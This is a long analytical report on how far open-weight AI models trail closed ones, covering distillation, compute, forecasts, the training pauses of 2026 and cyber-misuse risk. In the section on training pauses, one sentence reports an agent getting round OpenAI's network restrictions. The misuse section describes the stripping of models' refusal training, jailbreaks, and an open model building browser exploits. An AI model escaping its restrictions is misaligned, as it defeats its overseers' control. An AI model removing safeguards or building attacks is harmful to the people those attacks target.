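| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
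| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B model nearly matched R1's score on MATH but scored 22 points lower on the science questions. A developer who tested only on MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's ability distillation had transferred.

Epoch AI's essay therefore looks for cases where a distilled model kept a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat other open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they learned from, yet users who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini preferred the larger model only 56% of the time. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold but not tenfold.

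Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks that the Chinese lag, which the Economist article puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. The article doesn't give his method, but the formula allows a rough check. A d-fold saving in compute shortens the lag by ln d ÷ ln a years. At a = 16, an extra three to six months corresponds to a two- to fourfold saving, which fits Epoch AI's guess. This check is loose, partly because the estimate of 16 already includes models that learned from other models' outputs.

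America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* goes further and treats the steadiness of the lag as evidence of distillation, on the grounds that independent work wouldn't produce such a regular delay. But the formula gives a constant lag whenever R and a stay constant, even without distillation.

The opposing arguments are mostly about when developers use distillation in training. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that developers use it to start a model off in a new domain, with around a million worked examples. A long period of reinforcement learning follows, in which the model learns from its own attempts. As that stage has grown, distillation has contributed a smaller share of the final performance. He adds that the strongest closed model is often not the best teacher, and that Claude Fable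 5 probably came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* also describes distillation mainly as a way to save money. American companies pay human experts, through data suppliers such as Scale and Mercor, to write out solutions. Chinese companies get similar material more cheaply from American models, and if they lost that source, they could hire Chinese experts. Both writers work on open models, and Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so they have some stake in the question, as Anthropic does.

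ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that this was making it fall behind. That suggests distillation makes a difference for a large developer with plenty of money, though the evidence is one executive's remark, reported second-hand and without figures. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

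The evidence best supports the view that distillation probably shortens the lag by some months, but that building a model like Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 consists mostly of other work. Anthropic says that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that holds, the lags of the next few open-weight releases will be better evidence of how much distillation helps than any of these estimates.

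### Why ten times the compute buys only a few points

Lambert is surprised that the leading American companies have only a fairly small lead despite having far more compute, data and users. He suggests that each tenfold increase in compute may add about the same number of points to a model's scores.

Epoch AI's figures allow a crude estimate of how far a developer with less compute would trail. Alibaba released Qwen3-235B Thinking 13 days before GPT-5. GPT-5 took about 14 times as much compute and scored 4.2 points higher, which works out to about 3.7 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, 3.7 points is a little over three months of progress. A developer who always had a tenth of the frontier's compute and equally good methods would therefore trail by about three months.

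One pair of models is a weak basis for this estimate, and both the compute figure for GPT-5 and the two scores have wide margins of error. Ho and colleagues had to estimate the same relation from only 12 Llama models for their main calculation of a, and much of the uncertainty in their result comes from this step. Alibaba may also have trained on closed models' outputs, in which case compute alone is worth more than 3.7 points.

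The idea fits the other figures. If each tenfold increase in compute were worth 15 points, open-weight models would be a year or more behind. The idea also agrees with Epoch AI's view that the gap in capability has stayed about constant because the gap in compute has too. Epoch AI still concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, and that compute is the biggest factor in who competes at the frontier. A steady lag of several months is consistent with those conclusions.

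### Knowing it can be done, and hiring people who have done it

A closed release shows competitors that a result is possible, which helps them avoid putting resources into approaches that lead nowhere. Epoch AI's best example is RoseTTAFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. An academic team published it in July 2021, about seven months after DeepMind had shown the results of AlphaFold 2, and knew only the broad outline of DeepMind's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the training compute.

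DeepSeek may owe its start as a language model developer to ChatGPT. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites an unnamed source who said that the company was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and would probably be working on self-driving cars today without it. After seeing ChatGPT, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, decided that language models were worth betting on.

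These cases make the effect plausible but don't show how much time it saves. The quick response to o1 is hard to interpret because, within a few months, developers both learned that reasoning models worked and began to learn how to build them. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, but this is a rumour, and Anthropic has plenty of compute.

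The movement of researchers is the explanation with the weakest support. People do carry knowledge from large companies to smaller ones, such as from OpenAI to Mistral, but they also move the other way, where pay is higher. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. China still has a great deal of talent. More than half of the top AI researchers, judged by papers at a leading conference, are of Chinese origin, though that count includes people working in the United States.

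Research on other industries also suggests that knowledge spreading between competitors has a modest effect. Epoch AI cites a study in which a 10% rise in research spending by companies working on similar technology went with a 2–3% rise in a firm's own market value. That figure covers every way knowledge spreads, including hiring, and Epoch AI doubts that an effect of that size could offset a tenfold difference in compute.

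## Will the lag close, hold or widen?

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) takes its title from a projection of when open-weight models would draw level with closed ones. The lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index began to shrink around the summer of 2024. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the decline and extended it to zero. He didn't trust the result and repeated the calculation on 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks. The average lag across those was nearly flat at just under five months.

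### The forecast and the result

On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. Amazon Ergo, the major release closest to that date, came out two days earlier and was about six months behind. The falling line was therefore wrong by three months and the flat one by a little under two months.

Neither check is exact, because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its Intelligence Index twice between the forecast and its target date, and Raschka used a different index. But the forecast was failing on the older tests too. In version 4.3, the last before the October rebuild, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still three points behind the best closed model.

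Most of the decline that Dborin extended came from coding. On Artificial Analysis's coding index, the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests it grew moderately. The flat average hides these opposite trends. It is also weaker evidence than 18 benchmarks would suggest, because four are composite indexes that probably share tests with the rest, and others, such as MATH-500, are too easy to separate the leading models.

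### Why a straight line fails

The lag shrinks when open-weight models make the same progress in less time than closed models took. By yaroslavvb's count, the lag on the Intelligence Index was 9.8 months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. To fall steadily from there to zero in December 2026, it would have to shrink by about five months a year, so open-weight developers would have to cover 17 months of closed-model progress every 12 months.

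Open-weight developers can gain on closed ones while they are well behind, because closed models show which results are possible and supply text to train on, and because methods leak or get published. This help shrinks as the lag does. With no lag, open-weight developers would have to find every improvement themselves, so a lag that shrinks through imitation should level off before it reaches zero. Extending the same trend line to December 2027 would put open-weight models five months ahead, which the data behind the line doesn't support.

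Cloutier and colleagues report that the catch-up time has halved with each era, a more plausible trend because it never reaches zero. If it continued, the catch-up time would fall from 4.8 months in the agent era to about 2.4 months in a fourth era, though that era could easily break the pattern.

Any projection of the lag also depends on closed developers keeping their present pace. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above any earlier model.

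### The case for closing

Open-weight developers can now greatly improve a model without building a new one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more compute spent on post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot published the K3.1 Pro weights about 100 days after those of K3, and the lag at release fell from 95 days to 64. Moonshot says each increase in reinforcement learning compute now brings predictable gains. Its own test of long coding tasks shows a modest gain, from 56% to 61%.

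There are also more developers of open-weight models than a year ago. Nvidia and Reflection, an American start-up, released open models in the same week of October, according to PYMNTS. Reflection had more than 40 partners at launch, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Mistral followed in November and Amazon in December. The open lag depends only on the best open-weight model, so each serious competitor raises the chance of a strong model appearing early. Amazon can also afford to give weights away for a long time. Its net income was $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $20.7 billion in the third, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026).

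So far most of the new entrants are too weak to affect the lag. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on several outside tests and on a private set of tasks from its businesses, which range from retail to chip design. It kept the data for the private set out of training. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of these models solved in one attempt on two of the outside tests and on the private set.

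| Model | Access | DeepSWE (coding) | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| Amazon Ergo | Open-weight | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 69.2 | 6.3 | 55.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open-weight | 59.1 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
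| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Open-weight | 56.6 | 1.0 | 28.1 |

Ergo is the exception among the newcomers, since it beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's private tasks. But Amazon both chose those tasks and trained Ergo, so the model may suit Amazon's work even if it never saw the test. Ergo trailed Kimi on both outside tests in the table, although Amazon ranks it first among open-weight models on another coding test, FrontierSWE v2.

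### What a training pause does to the lag

Closed developers paused some of their training in 2026 for safety reasons, which seems to give open-weight developers time to catch up. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After an agent got round OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September, the company paused all other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

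If the best closed models stopped improving for six weeks while open-weight developers carried on, the lag would not change at first, because it is measured against closed models that are already out. It would shrink only when open-weight models reached the level at which the closed ones had stopped, because every closed model above that level would have come out six weeks late. The pause could shorten the lag by six weeks at most, and only once. The clearest example of this effect is the long plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which left Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind.

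The pauses of 2026 were much shorter, and OpenAI's affected only one of several leading companies. If Anthropic would have set the next record anyway, a pause at OpenAI does not delay the frontier. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, so a two-week pause is about a quarter of the normal wait. The closed frontier also rose faster in the autumn than in the summer. Any effect on the lag should appear in 2027, when open-weight models reach the level of November's closed flagships, and it will probably be too small to distinguish from noise.

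Shelving a release is different from pausing training. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have shortened the measured lag, which counts only public models, but it did not change OpenAI's real lead over open-weight developers.

If every closed developer stopped training for six months while open-weight developers continued, the open-weight developers could in principle close most or all of the present lag.

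### The case for holding

Lambert argued in February that open models were in "perpetual catch-up". Every four to six months, he wrote, a new release convinces people that open models are closer than ever, but the gap stays at about six months. He thinks a future lag of six to nine months is by far the most likely outcome.

Part of his argument is that the leading companies understand better than anyone else which abilities matter, and that they keep making new kinds of valuable work possible while open-weight developers are still matching the last kind. He also thinks that distillation helps followers less than it used to. In his view, open models could take the lead only through a fundamental innovation, such as a way for developers to merge and share the expert modules inside their models, or one that cut the cost of training by a factor of 100 or more. If that happens, he expects it in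 China, where developers build openly on each other's work.

The lag may also stabilize on its own, because the further behind a developer is, the more published work and finished models it has to learn from. Under the catch-up model, the lag also stays constant as long as the compute ratio between the two sides and the pace of improvement in training methods don't change.

Lambert's view that the lag is steady has held up better than his estimate of its size. Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind on Raschka's index in December, half the six months at the low end of Lambert's range. Lambert might object that such indexes make open models look better than they are, as he suspected of the Intelligence Index in February. CAISI's estimates of six and eight months are within his range. He also predicted that coding would be the one field where open models stay close behind, because so much code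 is public and programs can check the answers. Dborin's coding result fits that prediction well.

### The case for widening

The pressure on Chinese developers increased in the autumn. The US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it lacks advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese chips are a poor substitute so far. Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 50 quadrillion. American companies have also made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware concludes that the Chinese lag, now three to six months, could grow to nine.

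That estimate comes with no calculation, and it rests partly on Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months, which covers only hacking. The catch-up model shows roughly what a nine-month lag would require. If the compute needed to reach a given level falls 16-fold a year, halving a follower's relative compute adds three months to its lag. For the lag to grow from six months to nine, Chinese developers would therefore have to lose about half of their compute relative to American ones, which is possible if they depended heavily on rented chips.

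These limits apply only to Chinese developers. If Moonshot and Z.ai slowed down, the open lag would depend on Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral and Reflection, whose access to chips is not restricted in this way. Ergo is already about six months behind, so the open lag might grow less than the Chinese one.

Private data and feedback from users could widen the lag, whoever develops the open-weight models. In Amazon's results, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5 by about seven points on DeepSWE but trailed it by 27 on Amazon's private tasks. Amazon had no obvious reason to make closed models look better than its own, so Claude's lead over Kimi on those tasks is more credible than Ergo's. A plausible explanation for Claude's lead is that closed developers see far more real work from paying customers. But Kimi also beat GPT-5.5 on the private tasks, and GPT-5.5 came out a little over six months before Kimi's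 weights. If no better closed model existed when GPT-5.5 came out, the 27-point gap corresponds to a lag of about six months or less.

The most serious possibility is that AI speeds up research inside the closed companies, which could widen the lag. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of these agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, and the heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months.

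OpenAI stresses that people are still central to the work. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write code for running models. Usage and task success also don't show that models are improving faster. Open-weight developers can use coding agents too, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the only part of the gain exclusive to closed companies comes from their unreleased models and the money to run agents on this scale.

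If closed research did speed up, the score gap would start to grow immediately, but the lag would grow only after a delay. Suppose open-weight models are four months behind and keep their current pace, while the closed frontier doubles its pace today. For the next four months, open-weight models would be reaching levels that closed models set at the old pace, so the lag would stay at four months. After that, it would grow by half a month every month. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only three months behind but 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2. That score gap could be the start of a widening lag or the result of one unusually strong release.

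### Who decides whether weights come out

The open lag also depends on whether and when developers publish their models. The table lists the main open and withheld flagships since July.

| Model | First announced or offered | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Mid-July 2026 | Late July |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August | Published |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | Two weeks later |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November |
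| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Withheld |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December | Same day |

The delays are short, but they make up a larger share of the lag as it shrinks. Moonshot's 12-day delay with Kimi K3.1 Pro was nearly a fifth of the model's 64-day lag. A constant delay adds a constant amount to the lag, so delays would widen it over time only if they kept growing.

Developers can also weaken a model before publishing it. Moonshot cut data about hacking from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Metro Libre reports that, by Moonshot's own figures, the published model solves 81% of the problems on a hard hacking test and an unrestricted version solves 90.5%. If other developers do the same, their published models will trail the best closed models in hacking by more than their unpublished ones do.

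Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without open weights, returning to its usual practice for the Max line after one exception. That exception was Qwen3.8-Max, the first Max model with public weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). The decision still looks like a retreat, and Stan (2026) contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba promises smaller open-weight Qwen4 models but has given no sizes or dates, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*.

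Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, but that probably made little difference to the open lag in December, because in Alibaba's own charts the model was level with Kimi K3.1 Pro on DeepSWE and 19 points behind it on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Meta kept its first Muse Spark model closed after years of publishing Llama. It also has an open version, which scored less than half as much as Ergo when Amazon compared them on its own tasks.

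Moonshot's choices matter far more. If it had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the best open-weight models would have been about six months behind on 3 December instead of three. One company could therefore double the lag without anyone's research slowing down. Moonshot has some commercial reason to keep its models closed, since hosting companies can sell access to a model that Moonshot paid to train. Its licence already requires large hosts to sign an agreement, and Amazon restricts resale of Ergo by companies with more than $20 million in revenue.

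Governments could also affect the lag. The US government is considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to ABC Money. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI work, said customers feared that new rules would ban the models or force companies to disclose that they use them. Such rules would restrict use but not publication, so the weights would stay available to everyone else. Companies subject to a ban would be left with Ergo's longer lag.

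### What to look for in 2027

The lag seems most likely to stay between about three and seven months, and least likely to fall to zero. The average lag on many tests has been flat, and the fall in the lag on the Intelligence Index came mainly from coding. The mechanisms that could widen the lag are better supported than those that could close it, but most of the evidence for widening is only a few months old. The following results would favour each view.

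| What to watch | Closing | Holding | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date when an open-weight model reaches Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Progress Index | Before February 2027 | February to early August | After early August |
| Score gap on one fixed version of the Intelligence Index | Shrinks over several launches on both sides | Rises and falls with each launch | Grows over several launches |
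| Lag on tests other than coding | Falls | Stays flat | Keeps growing |
| Leading open-weight developers | Several match or pass Moonshot | One or two stay near the top | Moonshot or Z.ai withholds a flagship or delays weights by months |
| Pace of closed models | Slows, for example through a long pause | Stays about the same | Stays at the autumn's speed or rises |

The dates in the first row are measured from 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and extend to nine months, the top of Lambert's range. The test needs a stable scale, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the Progress Index moved by four points between November and December, so a near miss in early February or August would be weak evidence.

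## What does a lag of a few months mean for misuse?

A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, so the lag is how long a dangerous capability exists only in closed models, where developers can still control it. UK AISI argues that defenders can use that time.

### Preparation time

When a closed model becomes better at hacking, defenders with access to it can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Some months later, anyone can use an open-weight model with similar skill and without the closed developer's safeguards. AISI calls the time in between preparation time, and infers that it is short from its estimate of four to seven months. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already urged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences.

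Firefox is the best-documented case of a defender using this time. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026 after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits better models and its engineers' improvement at steering them and filtering out false alarms. Defenders therefore spend part of any preparation time learning to use the tools.

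Access to the strongest models is uneven. jyn's blog post *a year to fix security* describes two programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak, that worked with companies, governments and non-profits to fix flaws before open-weight models could find them. Both later became commercial products. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Defenders inside these programmes had almost five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August, while those outside had less time or had to work with a model that sometimes refused.

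### Why a release is permanent

A closed developer can monitor use, ban users and withdraw its model because requests pass through its own servers. These controls don't work on copies that people run privately. A developer that regrets a release can delete its download page and publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 postponed this loss of control but did not reduce it.

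In *Import AI 465*, Clark points out that most thinking about AI policy assumes a small number of companies that can intervene in how people use their models. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but he expects open release to bring a vast range of benefits.

The main safeguard that remains after a model's weights are released is its training to refuse harmful requests, and people with the weights can remove that training. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic found it could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while the model kept most of its normal abilities.

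CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when testers added a publicly known jailbreak. It never refused any of ten attack-building tasks from ExploitBench, which don't state a malicious purpose. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail.

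The contrast between the two hacking results makes sense because security testers build attacks for legitimate reasons, and the task alone doesn't show who is asking. CAISI treats its results as a minimum for how easily people could misuse the model because it left the refusals in place. The biology test recorded whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would help anyone cause harm. The lag estimates for hacking also don't apply to biology, where preparation would be harder because defenders can't fix a weakness by sending out an update.

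### The same lag, a different danger

The harm an open-weight model could do depends on its capabilities, which its lag behind closed models doesn't measure. CAISI put both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models in hacking. Yet GLM-5.2 completed no attack on ExploitBench in the British and American agencies' tests, while GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's. On a separate Anthropic test of attacks on compiled programs, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. The testers may have used different settings, but the rise from zero successes is hard to explain that way.

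If open-weight models stay a few months behind, they will reach any dangerous level of capability a few months after closed models do, and the lag gives no protection after that. CNAS (2026) therefore argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. It also recommends that the US Department of Commerce publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release.

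Absolute levels are also hard to use because nobody has agreed which level is dangerous, and success rates of 4% or 12% don't mark an obvious threshold. The dangerous level also changes, because an attack that works against a neglected system may fail against a well-maintained one. Defenders who use their preparation time well raise the skill an attacker needs, so the two ways of thinking about risk are less opposed than they look.

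Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, which a victim could trigger with one click. It succeeded against six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. These were all the releases between 17 September and 26 October, and each attack took 12 to 48 hours, according to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). All six attacks also used a previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla closed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, although a stronger model might succeed.

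Closed models had shown this kind of skill earlier in the year. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. The two tests differed too much to compare their success rates, but an open-weight model was able to do similar work a few months later.

### Whether four to seven months is enough

Mozilla had one of the earliest starts of any defender, and GLM-5.3 still broke six consecutive releases of its browser. The April repairs may have made attacks more expensive or less numerous, but nobody ran the comparison. Still, the result shows that the argument that a lag gives defenders time to prepare works better for old flaws than for new ones.

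Defenders can use a strong closed model to work through the backlog of old flaws and fix them before open-weight models catch up. Companies took a median of 43 days to install fixes for critical flaws in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Verizon figures in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). With a four-month lag, software makers would have about two and a half months to find and fix a flaw and still leave a typical customer time to install the fix. That is feasible for many products, though half of customers would take longer than 43 days.

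New flaws keep appearing, and each fix starts a new race between the people installing it and the people studying it. Once a capable open-weight model is out, the length of the lag doesn't affect these races. The security firm Dream saw an attacker build a working attack nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and aim it at government customers. Forty-three days is far too slow against that. Publishing more fixes also gives attackers more to study, so software makers would have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

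Attackers have already used open tools. In August, Axios reported Dream's finding that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches in late September and early October. The attacker used an open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which relies on public reports. DeepSeek's models were well behind GLM-5.3 in government hacking tests, so an attacker evidently doesn't need the best open-weight model. But if the attacker reached DeepSeek's model through the company's own service, the attack didn't depend on the weights being public.

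### From downloadable to runnable

Publishing a model's weights doesn't immediately let people run it on ordinary computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year. That year includes the lag between open and closed models, which Epoch estimated that autumn at three and a half months on average. Models that run at home therefore trailed the largest downloadable models by about eight and a half months at most.

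The table shows how much memory some open-weight models need when compressed to four bits per weight, and how many 32-gigabyte high-end consumer graphics cards would hold them. Running a model takes somewhat more memory than storing it.

| Model | Weights | Size at four bits | Cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |
| GLM-5.3 | 743 billion | 372 GB | 12 |
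| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 160 GB | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 |

Epoch AI's collection contains no later estimate for consumer cards. If the one-year lag still holds, models that run on a single card would match the general performance of April 2026's best closed models by about April 2027. They might take longer to match those models' hacking skills, because the August 2025 finding was about general performance and small models may do worse on long attacks.

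GLM-5.3-Flash is a sign that the second delay is getting shorter for people willing to spend more. According to jyn, just about anyone with some savings can run it day and night. It needs more memory than one consumer graphics card has, but because it is a mixture-of-experts model, a computer can keep part of it in ordinary memory and run it more slowly. In Anthropic's tests, it combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, with 20 minutes of human attention.

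Hardware is also a weak barrier against organised attackers, who can rent it. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor and ban its customers, much as a closed developer can. But a banned customer can move to another host or rent bare machines and install the weights. The second delay mostly holds back individuals without money. A criminal group or a government can use the model almost as soon as the weights are released.

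### The case for open weights

Defenders also benefit from published weights. A bank that runs a model on its own machines can search its code for flaws without sending the code to another company or qualifying for a restricted programme. Graphistry, a security software company, said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for near-frontier security work, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. The Axios article also describes hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get past GLM-5.2's refusals.

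Some safety research also needs the weights, including part of the work of AISI's own Model Transparency team. Published weights lower prices too. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that any company with servers can offer the model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The paper proposes that American companies release open-weight models on a regular schedule after independent risk tests, in return for legal protection to cooperate on security without breaking competition law.

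Supporters of open release also argue that only added risk should count. Attackers already have search engines, ordinary hacking tools, older open-weight models and closed models that they can sometimes trick. Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used mostly closed AI to plan attacks, according to a New York Times report summarised in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). If a new open-weight model does nothing these tools can't do, blocking its release loses its benefits without preventing any harm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that open models could present a higher risk, but suggested safety testing for all powerful models, open or closed.

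The argument is sound, but the answer depends on what a release is compared with. GLM-5.3 added real risk compared with GLM-5.2, because it could complete attacks that the older model couldn't. Another open-weight model as good as GLM-5.3 would add almost none. If each release is compared only with the previous one, ten small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous. Using a fixed baseline, such as the tools attackers had at the start of 2026, avoids this problem but counts the risk from earlier releases against the latest developer. Either way, added risk is measured against what attackers can already use, not by the lag between open and closed models.

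### How governments used the estimates in 2026

AISI used its estimate to urge defenders to prepare. In Washington, politicians and officials mostly used such figures to discuss competition with China, and often quoted the lag for Chinese models rather than the lag for open-weight models. In April, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, testified to the House select committee on China and cited Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

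On 8 September the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that CISA's acting director said the distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap". The agencies recommended that American companies detect suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. These measures are meant to lengthen the lag, whereas AISI's advice takes the lag as given.

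The most direct use of a lag estimate came on 20 November, when the House homeland security and China committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. They wrote that the assumption of Chinese models being "safely six months behind" no longer held in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their evidence was Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 built attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had come out five months earlier. The difference between five months and six is too small to support a change of policy, and a month before the committees published, Epoch AI had estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking. The committees have a much better argument in GLM-5.3's capabilities, which would be just as worrying if the lag were seven months.

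They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). They also propose a national initiative to build American open-weight models (Mint, *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*). These measures could reduce American dependence on Chinese developers, but they wouldn't stop an attacker anywhere from downloading the weights. A strong American open-weight model would give attackers another option unless it was released with the kind of testing the Manhattan Institute proposes. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

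Even a stable lag may not reassure officials who worry about dependence on Chinese AI. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, describes how cheap open models spread AI through factories, logistics and robotics. Chinese developers could gain from that use even if American models kept scoring higher on benchmarks.

Congress may soon have fewer official estimates to work from. The *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would require the government to report on China's advanced AI capabilities within 180 days of becoming law and then every year for three years. But CAISI, which produced the American government's lag estimates, has been renamed, has no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).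 Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI, its British counterpart, receives. Until it publishes again, American lawmakers will have to rely on AISI, on private groups such as Epoch AI, and on companies such as Anthropic that compete with the developers they assess.
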